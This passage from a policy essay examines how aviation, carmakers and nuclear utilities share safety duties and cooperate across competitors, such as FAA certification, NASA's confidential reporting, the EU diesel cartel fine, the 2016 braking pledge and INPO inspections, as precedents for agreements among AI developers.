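In her 2024 speech, Lina Khan blamed Boeing's decline on a lack of competition after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, which left it the only American maker of large airliners. According to ITIF, she argued that Boeing then spent less on innovation, let quality fall and treated its skilled workers as a cost. *FTC Chair Khan*, a summary of the speech by the law firm Mintz, describes her view that protecting such "national champions" makes an economy more brittle and breakthroughs less likely.

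ITIF replied that Airbus had a third of the world market by 1997, up from 16% a decade earlier, while Boeing had 60% and has steadily lost ground since. McDonnell Douglas was hardly a rival by then, as four of the five FTC commissioners who reviewed the merger said. ITIF is not neutral, having published an article called "Boeing Is Too Important to Fail" a month earlier, but the House committee's evidence supports it on this point. Boeing abandoned its plans for a new airplane when one customer threatened to buy from Airbus, which a company protected from competition would not have done.

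Khan's argument is stronger on how the government treated Boeing. The company had a serious competitor in Airbus, but its regulator was not independent enough. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, and the agency let Boeing's employees do most of the certification work.

ITIF concedes that a third explanation may have merit, that the merger replaced Boeing's engineering culture with one devoted to cutting costs. Harry Stonecipher, who joined Boeing from McDonnell Douglas as president, said in 2004 that he had intended to run the company "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends. That is about six times the estimated cost of developing a new airplane, so it is hard to argue that competition left Boeing unable to afford more testing.

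Airbus faced pressure from the same rivalry and had also put new engines on an older design, but no A320neo had crashed because of a design fault by the time regulators grounded the MAX. Competition gave Boeing a reason to hurry and keep training cheap, but it does not fully explain how Boeing's managers responded.

### Who could have made the MAX safe

The crashes support Amodei's argument that competition can reduce safety, and show that this can happen even in a closely regulated industry. But they do not show that Boeing needed an agreement with Airbus. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and it recommended simulator training. It could have done both before the first delivery.

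Boeing could probably have absorbed the cost of simulator training. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount it had promised Southwest would have taken less than a tenth of that. Simulator training might also have led some airlines to choose the A320neo, which would have cost Boeing more. But by January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion.

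Congress responded by making certification stricter, and none of the new duties depends on an agreement between Boeing and Airbus. If the two companies had agreed to delay their new airplanes, Boeing would have been under less pressure, but airlines would have waited longer for more efficient aircraft. MCAS might still have relied on one sensor, because a delay would not have required Boeing to tell the FAA what its engineers knew.

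## How aviation divides duties between each firm and the whole industry

The door plug case shows how American aviation divides safety duties between individual companies and the whole industry. Boeing could have kept the door plug on its airplane without help from Airbus. But it was building to rules that also apply to Airbus, under a regulator that can stop its deliveries. Airlines also tell one another about their mistakes, even though they compete for passengers.

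### From the design rule to the repair order

Five kinds of document apply to a part like the plug:

| Document | What it covers | Who writes or issues it | Who must comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness rule | Every large airliner design | The FAA, usually after public comment | Every manufacturer | The FAA, when it reviews a design |
| Type certificate | One design | The FAA | The manufacturer | The FAA and manufacturer's staff acting for it |
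| Production certificate | One company's system for building the design | The FAA | The manufacturer, including for parts it buys | FAA auditors |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | The FAA, or the manufacturer on its behalf | The manufacturer at delivery, then the owner | Whoever issues the certificate |
| Airworthiness directive | All aircraft that may share a fault | The FAA | Owners and operators | Operators inspect, under FAA oversight |

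Part 25 of the US aviation regulations sets the airworthiness rules for large airliners. According to the NTSB, the door plug counts as a principal part of the structure, so it had to meet a rule on fatigue and damage tolerance, the ability of a structure to stay safe despite cracks and wear.

An industry-wide rule protects passengers only from the hazards that regulators thought to include. The FAA's rule on doors, which it rewrote in *Design Standards for Fuselage Doors on Transport Category Airplanes* (2004), did not cover the plug. The rule requires, among other things, a way to keep the cabin from reaching an unsafe pressure if a door is not fully closed, latched and locked. But it applies only to doors that people can open without tools, and a mechanic needs tools to remove the plug's bolts.

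To get a type certificate, a manufacturer has to show that its own design meets the rules, but it does not need its competitors to agree to any part of the process. The FAA's *How it Works* describes seven phases of work shared between the company and the agency, beginning with a briefing on the proposed aircraft. OPB reported that the 737 MAX 10 went through thousands of hours of test flights before its approval in October 2026.

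A factory can build a sound design incorrectly, so the manufacturer also needs a production certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency first audits the company's organization, factory and quality system. The quality system must have 15 elements, including procedures for controlling documents, handling faulty parts and running internal audits. The company cannot transfer the certificate, and the FAA can suspend or revoke it.

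The certificate holder is still responsible when another company does the work. The NTSB explains that when FAA inspectors visited Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, they were formally auditing Boeing's control over Spirit, not Spirit itself. This part of the system is closest to what the AI companies' critics have in mind, because one named company answers for the whole product. But the FAA had few people to do the checking. When the Alaska Airlines jet was in production, the agency had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers to oversee Boeing's manufacturing, and only five of the inspectors were assigned to the 737.

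Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA can let a manufacturer issue these certificates on its behalf. The FAA (2026) says it stopped Boeing from doing so for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. So the FAA itself was issuing the 737 MAX certificates when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines jet in October 2023. But wall panels already hid the bolt holes by the time of this independent final check, so it could not make up for a missing record in the factory.

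From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and on July 20, 2026 it returned the whole job to Boeing. Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test delegated certification, although Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the results.

If a fault is found after delivery, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to owners and operators. The agency must first decide that the fault is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It decided this within a day when it grounded the 737-9s. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) estimated that each inspection would take up to eight hours and cost up to $680 in labor. Boeing proposed the inspection method, the FAA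 approved it, and the airlines had to make sure the work was done.

The FAA skipped public comment on that order because of the danger. Normally it asks for comments first, and competitors can respond. For a directive about door handles that could come loose, the FAA (2026) considered comments from Boeing, United Airlines, All Nippon Airways and Norse Atlantic Airways, among others.

Directives can also be preventive. In August 2026 the FAA ordered inspections for cracks near a galley door on an estimated 471 US-registered 737 MAXs, although Boeing said nobody had seen the problem on a MAX (FOX LA, *FAA orders inspections of hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets*, 2026).

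But the FAA does not always require inspections. An older model, the 737-900ER, has an identical door plug, and some airlines that chose to inspect theirs reported issues with the bolts. The FAA responded with a safety alert that only encouraged other operators to inspect theirs.

A directive solves a problem like the one the AI companies describe. An airline that voluntarily grounds its airplanes, as Alaska did, may lose passengers to competitors that keep flying the same model. Once the FAA grounds the model, no American airline can gain by being less careful, and the airlines do not need an agreement with one another.

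### Rules that competitors help to write

Aircraft makers and airlines have a say in the common rules. After a wide-body airliner lost a cargo door in flight in 1989, the main US airline association formed a task force to review door designs. The NTSB also made recommendations after investigating accidents in which doors opened. In 1996 the FAA assigned the subject to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which the industry and other groups advise the agency on new rules.

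The committee meets openly. An FAA notice for a two-day meeting in October 2002, for example, gave the place and agenda in advance, as the law on federal advisory committees requires. The FAA published its proposed door rule in January 2003 and received eight comments from three private citizens, two foreign regulators, an industry association, a pilots' association and one aircraft maker. The agency tightened one requirement after the British regulator pointed out that the danger began when a door unlatched, before it opened. It turned down several other suggestions. Although regulators can ground a model overnight, agreeing on a general standard may take many years. The door rule took effect in June 2004, 15 years after the cargo door accident.

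The new door rule was partly meant to align American and European rules, which regulators had been trying to do since 1988. Manufacturers wanted this because meeting two sets of rules cost more, often without making an airplane safer. The FAA expected the rule to impose a measurable cost, about $750,000, on only one American manufacturer, because most designs already complied.

That low cost could mean that the rule turned good practice into a minimum for later designs, or that the industry had helped write a rule that required little of it. The first explanation seems better for doors, since some of the requirements came from the NTSB, which does not sell airplanes. But the second is a reasonable concern about committees in general, because the companies usually know the most about a technology and also have the most to lose from a strict rule.

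The FAA often leaves companies some choice about how to comply. Its guidance on the door rule, *Fuselage Doors and Hatches* (2005), describes "an acceptable means" of showing that a design meets the requirements. In other areas, experts from competing companies jointly write consensus standards that serve the same purpose.

The best-known standard is DO-178C, which covers software on aircraft. RTCA, a private American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE developed it with manufacturers, suppliers and regulators and published it in 2011. It sorts software into five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. At the highest level, where a failure could be catastrophic, a company must produce the most evidence that its code meets the requirements and has been thoroughly tested. The FAA accepts compliance with DO-178C as one way to satisfy its rules. Competitors can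 follow the standard without showing one another their code.

DO-178C is mainly about whether software does what its designers specified. A company could follow the standard faithfully and still build a dangerous system if it specified the wrong thing. Boeing made this kind of mistake when it let MCAS rely on one sensor. Someone therefore also has to examine the design of the whole airplane.

### Confidential reports to NASA

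In December 1974 TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

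The comparison with Boeing's doors leaves out problems like this one. TWA was responsible for its own flights, but its competitor United had information that might have saved this one. However careful United was internally, it could not have helped without sharing that information outside the company.

The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the system would not work if the FAA received the reports, and suggested sending them to NASA, which does not regulate pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976 with funding from the FAA.

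The NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They may telephone the person for more detail.
3. If the hazard needs attention, NASA alerts an organization that can do something about it, without identifying the source.
4. NASA returns the part of the form with the person's name and destroys the original report. It puts selected accounts in a public database.

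NASA also removes company names, so an airline's competitors cannot easily use its employees' candor against it. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will not fine a person who reported the violation to NASA within ten days or suspend their license, provided that the violation was accidental and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. This protection excludes crimes and accidents. A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, with the same exclusions.

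By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 alerts. Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023, as more people learned about the system and became willing to use it. Flying became much safer over the same period, so these numbers do not measure danger.

The reporting system has real benefits, but they are hard to count. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. Linda Connell, who ran the system, told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that its reports had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation among the crew during critical parts of a flight. However, NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so recipients can ignore its alerts.

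Other countries have copied the idea, beginning with Britain in 1982. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for world aviation, has also incorporated it. According to NASA, Annex 19 to ICAO's founding convention covers how member states should set up voluntary reporting systems.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

ASRS collects individual reports. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) looks for patterns across the industry and recommends what to do about them.

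The team grew out of public alarm over airline safety in 1996. In February 1997, a White House commission proposed cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The FAA and the aviation industry formed the team that year. Its target was similar: to reduce the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 80% by 2007, according to *CAST Safety Enhancements*.

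Government officials, airlines, unions and manufacturers all work on the team. *Safer Skies*, from the pilots' union ALPA, describes joint groups that analyzed particular kinds of accident, such as runway collisions or crashes into terrain by airplanes still under control, and other groups that worked to implement solutions. By 2018, members had adopted more than 100 of the team's measures, which it calls safety enhancements.

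At first the team relied mostly on accident investigations. As accidents became rarer, it needed other evidence. Since about 2008 it has had a program to combine safety data from many companies. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) counted 46 scheduled airlines and five manufacturers among the participants. The data came from operators responsible for 99% of US airline flights.

For example, airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that the system sometimes went off when pilots thought there was no danger, and that some pilots were starting to take the warnings less seriously. Analysts used the shared data to work out what set off the false alarms. The team then recommended two changes, and pilots reported fewer false alarms. A single airline might have noticed the false alarms, but it would have had much less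 data to find the cause.

Airlines can choose whether to adopt the team's measures. However, FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team identifies, and an airline that has not may face closer surveillance.

The risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than the target, according to the FAA. *CAST Safety Enhancements* credits the team's measures for the fall. The FAA more cautiously credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". An account of the program published by the US car-safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), also attributes only part of the fall to voluntary measures.

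The cautious version is right, because nobody can separate these causes with the available figures. No airlines were assigned to go without the team's advice, so there is no comparison group. Airlines were also replacing old airplanes with safer ones in the same years. The FAA made terrain warning systems compulsory on airliners during the period, so part of the credit for any crashes they prevented belongs to regulation. Fatal accidents are also so rare that one crash at the beginning or end of the period can change the percentage a lot. The team probably helped, since its measures targeted the kinds of accident that then nearly disappeared, but the 83% does not show how much.

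The team next aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Even when information is shared, someone still has to act on it.

### Where the cooperation stops

The government takes part in all of these arrangements. The FAA decides which of its committees' recommendations become rules, and whether following a private standard satisfies those rules. It pays for NASA's reporting system and helped found the safety team. It also helps run a twice-yearly meeting where more than 800 safety professionals, many from competing companies, compare problems and solutions in confidence.

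The companies have to share the results. A new manufacturer can read the door rule and obtain DO-178C as easily as Boeing can. Incident data is more protected than the standards, because people would stop reporting incidents if doing so lost them their licenses or embarrassed their employers. But NASA publishes many of the reports after removing the names, so outsiders can learn from them too.

As the FAA and NASA describe them, none of these programs involve prices, how many aircraft a company builds, or when it introduces a new model. Boeing and Airbus work to similar door standards and still compete hard on all three. When the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again, Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) described the change as part of Boeing's effort to deliver more airplanes and challenge Airbus.

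Aviation has some exemptions from antitrust law. For example, the US Department of Transportation lets certain international airline alliances coordinate fares and schedules. But the case for those exemptions rests on commercial benefits such as easier connections, and has little to do with preventing crashes. The legal protection that made incident sharing possible was the FAA's promise not to punish pilots for honest mistakes. Neither the FAA nor NASA lists antitrust relief among the reasons the system works.

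Aviation therefore relies heavily on common standards and incident sharing, but not on agreements between firms about output. Its safety rules can still slow a company a great deal. Airlines could not put the long-delayed 737 MAX 10 into service until the FAA had approved it, and Airbus did not have to delay anything to match.

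## Carmakers' agreements on pollution controls and automatic braking

The aviation industry works together on safety, but each manufacturer decides for itself when to launch a product. Carmakers have sometimes made similar decisions together. In 1969 the US government accused them of jointly delaying pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission found that three German groups had illegally coordinated how their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. In 2016, however, American regulators helped 20 carmakers make a joint promise about automatic brakes. The three cases show when agreements between competitors make products safer and when they make them less safe.

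### The smog case of 1969

Car exhaust caused about 60% of American air pollution in the late 1960s, according to Time's news report *Autos*. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to develop pollution controls together, and since 1955 they had shared their patents on such equipment. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hold the technology back from as early as 1953. The department named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

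The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), described the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition at every stage, from research to installation, and also in the purchase of patents from outsiders. Joint research can speed up an invention, but a company that has to share its inventions gains no lead over its rivals from them. If the companies also agree on when to install the equipment, none loses customers by being late.

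No court decided whether this had happened. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. The government then brought a civil case, which the companies settled after eight months of negotiation. They paid no fine and refused to admit liability. Several states, counties and cities objected, because an admission would have helped them sue for damages. The judge approved the settlement but ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that the objectors could ask for it. Later private lawsuits did not resolve the question either. According to Hall Approved's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue in their case.

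The settlement took the form of a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The 1969 decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981 the Justice Department and the companies agreed to relax it. The judge set that deal aside because they had skipped the public explanation and comment that the law required. The following year the same court issued a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), with these main terms:

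- The companies could not conspire to limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution controls.
- They could not agree to delay installation, or otherwise restrict each company's own decision about when to install a device.
- They could not agree to withhold their individual views from agencies that set emission or safety standards.
- They had to license the older patents they had shared, free of royalties, to anyone who applied.
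- They had to give the Justice Department a copy of any new agreement to share future patents on this equipment or to restrict publicity about research.

The companies could still do joint research and could submit joint statements to regulators. The judgment expired after five years.

The term about individual views addresses a problem for regulators, who need to know what is technically possible when they set an emission limit. Manufacturers usually know this first. If one of them is free to report that a device is ready, the others will find it hard to maintain that nobody can build it. AI developers are in a similar position when they advise governments on which safeguards are practical.

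### Diesel exhaust and the size of a tank

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and irritate the lungs. Many diesel cars use selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, where a catalyst helps turn the NOx into nitrogen and water. Removing more NOx generally takes more AdBlue, so the car needs either a bigger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills. A manufacturer that chooses a small tank and a long distance between refills therefore limits how much NOx the car can remove.

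Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about this system. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, summarizes what they did wrong. Between June 2009 and October 2014 they coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also shared their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption.

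The law already limited NOx emissions, so the Commission was concerned about competition to do better than the law required. It said in a press release, reprinted by EUbusiness, that the companies had "removed the uncertainty" about one another's plans for this extra cleaning. A carmaker that fears a rival will sell a cleaner car has a reason to improve its own, but loses that reason when it knows the rival's plans.

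The fines came to about €875 million, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. BMW's share was €372.8 million, which leaves about €502 million for Volkswagen.

BMW and Volkswagen accepted the outcome of the case but denied doing any harm. Rebstock said in a BMW press release, *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, that the talks were meant to help create a network for refilling AdBlue and that the companies had told the oil industry and trade associations about them. BMW also said its tanks were much larger than the working groups had agreed, and that the Commission had acknowledged this. The Commission had dropped its more serious allegations against BMW, including one about software to restrict AdBlue dosing. Volkswagen complained that the Commission had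 fined it for talks whose contents "were never implemented", according to PBS's *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion*.

The objectors are interested parties, but their objections weaken the case as evidence that the cars were dirtier as a result. The Commission did not have to show that they were, because it treated the conduct as illegal by its nature, for limiting technical development. The case was separate from Volkswagen's use of illegal software to cheat emission tests, and BMW said the Commission had found no sign that the companies colluded over such software.

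The letter is unusually useful because it also lists eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further:

- developing a shared software platform for AdBlue dosing, because each company entered its own data for each model
- concentrating their joint work on liquid AdBlue systems, because each remained free to develop and sell other technologies
- standardizing the filler neck, so that any bottle or pump would fit any car
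- writing minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company could demand more
- discussing quality standards for AdBlue itself
- discussing how a car should warn its driver that the tank is running low
- planning a refill network, provided that they shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form
- preparing a common position on future emission laws, provided that they did not use it to coordinate what they sold

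So the companies were allowed to cooperate on much of the system, but they got into trouble for coordinating on the tank and the range, which helped determine how clean each car could be. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, told reporters that cooperation was acceptable when it brought in new technology faster, but that companies must not coordinate to "limit the full potential of any type of technology", PBS reported.

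### The braking pledge of 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not react in time. In September 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organization, challenged carmakers to make the system standard. After a series of meetings, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to do so.

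Under the terms that IIHS (2016) published, the carmakers would fit the system to virtually all cars and light trucks of up to 8,500 pounds by September 2022, and to those of up to 10,000 pounds by September 2025. The brakes had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both tests. Each company's letter of commitment and yearly progress went into a public docket, and the magazine Consumer Reports helped to monitor them. The terms allowed companies to fit better brakes or to fit them sooner.

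NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years earlier than a regulation could. The Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) quoted Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, who thought the required performance was so low that the pledge would save few lives, if any.

The companies kept their promise, though at very different speeds. By 2020, ten had already reached the target for lighter vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*. Ford had equipped 62% of its heavier vehicles, while General Motors and Mercedes-Benz had equipped none. All 20 companies met the target for lighter vehicles by 2023. Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, had by then equipped 47% of its heavier vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty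 vehicles*. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported in December that Stellantis had completed the pledge by reaching 100% in the year to August 2026.

The best evidence on whether automatic braking works comes from another joint project. In the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), 11 carmakers and the government pool data through MITRE, an independent organization that analyzes it. For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), nine of the carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes. It then compared vehicles with and without automatic braking, using as a control the types of crash that the braking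 should not affect.

Vehicles with automatic braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often, and 55% less often in crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Older systems reduced rear-end crashes of all severities by 44%, and newer ones by 53%. Automatic braking for pedestrians was much less effective. It reduced frontal crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%, and there were too few deaths and serious injuries to measure its effect on them reliably.

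These figures measure the effect of automatic braking, not of the pledge. Some carmakers would have fitted the brakes anyway, since insurers and safety ratings rewarded them, and nobody can observe what the industry would have done without the pledge. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, but it also helped to negotiate the pledge. The results also do not fully answer Ditlow. Many of the cars in the study probably had better brakes than the pledge required, so the study does not show how well brakes that only just met the minimum would work.

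IIHS encouraged carmakers to go beyond the minimum by making its tests harder. It introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and later added a nighttime version. In 2024 it replaced the original vehicle-to-vehicle test with one that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. A company could score well on these tests regardless of what its rivals did.

### The federal braking rule

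In 2021 Congress ordered the Transportation Department to write a binding standard. NHTSA issued it in May 2024. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, it demands far more than the pledge:

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow the car by 5 to 10 mph in low-speed tests | Avoid a collision completely at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
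| Who must comply | The 20 companies that signed | Every maker of new cars and light trucks |
| Share of vehicles | At least 95% | All |
| Deadline | 2022 for lighter vehicles, 2025 for heavier ones | September 2029 for most manufacturers |

NHTSA estimates that the new standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. Carmakers and their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked the agency to reconsider it. In November 2024 the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one of the pedestrian tests, but left the rule largely unchanged (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance's president called this "a disastrous decision" that would make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety, and the group challenged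 the rule in court in January 2025. The court paused the case in February while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to give most manufacturers until September 2031 to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems still struggled to avoid contact at high speeds and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The public can still comment on the proposal, so the 2029 deadline stands for now.

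The pledge therefore worked faster than the rule, and by a wider margin than NHTSA expected in 2016, when it thought a regulation could be in force by 2025. But the companies promised only what all 20 could accept, and many of them resisted when the government asked for more. A voluntary agreement is likely to have this weakness whenever the least willing member has to sign. The pledge might also have made a strong rule seem less urgent, although Congress demanded one before the companies had fulfilled the pledge.

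### The 1966 vehicle safety law

NHTSA can issue such rules under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Before the act, there was no general federal safety standard for new cars, and a manufacturer that added safety equipment risked being undercut on price by a competitor that left it out. The act required the government to set minimum standards for every new vehicle sold in the United States. The first standards took effect in the late 1960s and included rules for seat belts and for steering columns that give way in a crash.

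The system for cars is less intrusive than the one for aircraft. Carmakers do not need a type certificate before they sell a new model. Each company certifies that its own vehicles meet the standards, and the government can test them afterward and order a recall.

The law addressed the competitive worry that the AI companies describe, and the carmakers did not have to promise one another anything. General Motors had to install seat belts regardless of what Ford wanted, and so did foreign manufacturers selling cars in the United States. A company could also exceed the standard. The disadvantage is that the government has to know enough to write a good standard and be willing to enforce it, and the braking rule shows how long that can take.

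### Floors and ceilings

An agreement sets a safety floor if companies may do more than it requires, and a ceiling if they may not. The 2016 pledge set a floor, since a carmaker that fitted excellent brakes in 2017 was still keeping it. If the government's allegations in the smog case were true, that agreement set a ceiling, since a carmaker that installed pollution controls early would have been breaking it.

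| | Smog controls (alleged) | Diesel exhaust | Braking pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay the equipment | Coordinate tank sizes and refill ranges | Fit the equipment sooner |
| Openness | The government knew of the joint research | BMW says the talks were not secret | Public terms and yearly progress reports |
| Government role | Encouraged the research, then sued | Fined two of the three groups | Proposed the pledge and monitored it |
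| Freedom to do better | None on installation dates | BMW says it used larger tanks | Complete |

Companies' freedom to do better than the agreement requires matters more than the other features. Openness makes an agreement easier to check, but BMW was fined even though it claimed to have told outsiders about the talks. Government encouragement is not enough either, since the smog case began with joint research that the government wanted. A good purpose is also not enough, because companies can almost always describe one.

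The diesel case is the hardest to classify, because BMW apparently did exceed the agreed sizes. The Commission answered that competitors can weaken the incentive to improve just by telling one another what they plan. An agreement may therefore limit improvement even if no company has promised to stay within it. A minimum standard can also limit improvement if every company stops once it has met the standard. Automatic brakes kept improving partly because IIHS kept publishing harder tests, so a pledge of this kind works better when someone outside the industry rewards companies for exceeding it.

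AI developers would set a floor if they agreed to run the same minimum tests before releasing a model, as long as each could still test more thoroughly or wait longer. The braking pledge also set a floor, and its published terms did not include an antitrust exemption. If developers agreed that none would offer stronger safeguards than the others, they would set a ceiling like the one the Commission punished.

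A joint slowdown is harder to classify. The alleged or proven agreements in the smog and diesel cases held back the remedy, cleaner exhaust. Amodei wants to hold back the growth of capabilities, which he regards as the source of the danger, so the car cases are not a direct precedent against him. But capabilities are also what AI companies sell, so a joint limit on them would restrict the product even if it did not restrict safety. It would be closer to an agreement between carmakers to limit engine power, which might save lives but would also free each carmaker from having to build a better engine than its rivals.

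## Nuclear and chemical companies that police one another

The carmakers' braking pledge covered one piece of equipment. American nuclear companies had gone much further in 1979, when they set up an organization to inspect all their plants, grade them and press the worst to improve. About a decade later, the chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker checks. In both industries, companies wanted to protect their shared reputation. Several writers now recommend the nuclear model to AI developers.

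### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a power plant in Pennsylvania. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate wanted stricter government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

They had a selfish reason to do so. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe how poor safety practices had been before the accident, when each utility ran its plants with little regard to the others. Afterward the utilities understood that a meltdown at any plant could turn the public against all of them, however safely each ran its own plants. Their fear was realistic, since the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival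 of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors, as Camacho (2026) recounts in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

When an accident at one company damages the reputation of others in the same business, those companies have the money and expertise to intervene. The externalities in the AI debate, by contrast, fall on bystanders, who can usually do little to prevent an accident.

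### How INPO inspects a plant

In 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, which the utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, in four steps:

1. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the plant. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities just for that inspection.
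2. The team spent two weeks at the plant, where it also watched the operators handle exercises in a simulator.
3. It took another week or two to write a report and go over it with INPO's president.
4. The plant replied with a plan to correct the problems. INPO passed useful lessons on to other plants without naming the site.

Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president read out the grades to the utilities' chief executives in private. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

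The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, could see the grades and charged lower premiums for better sites. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every operator must also help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant. As Reddy points out in an essay on insuring AI, this gives each operator a financial stake in the others' safety.

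INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can order a plant to close. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and several letters but was not satisfied with the owner's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure alone had not been enough, and removing the managers took more than three years even with the regulator's help.

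### What the performance figures prove

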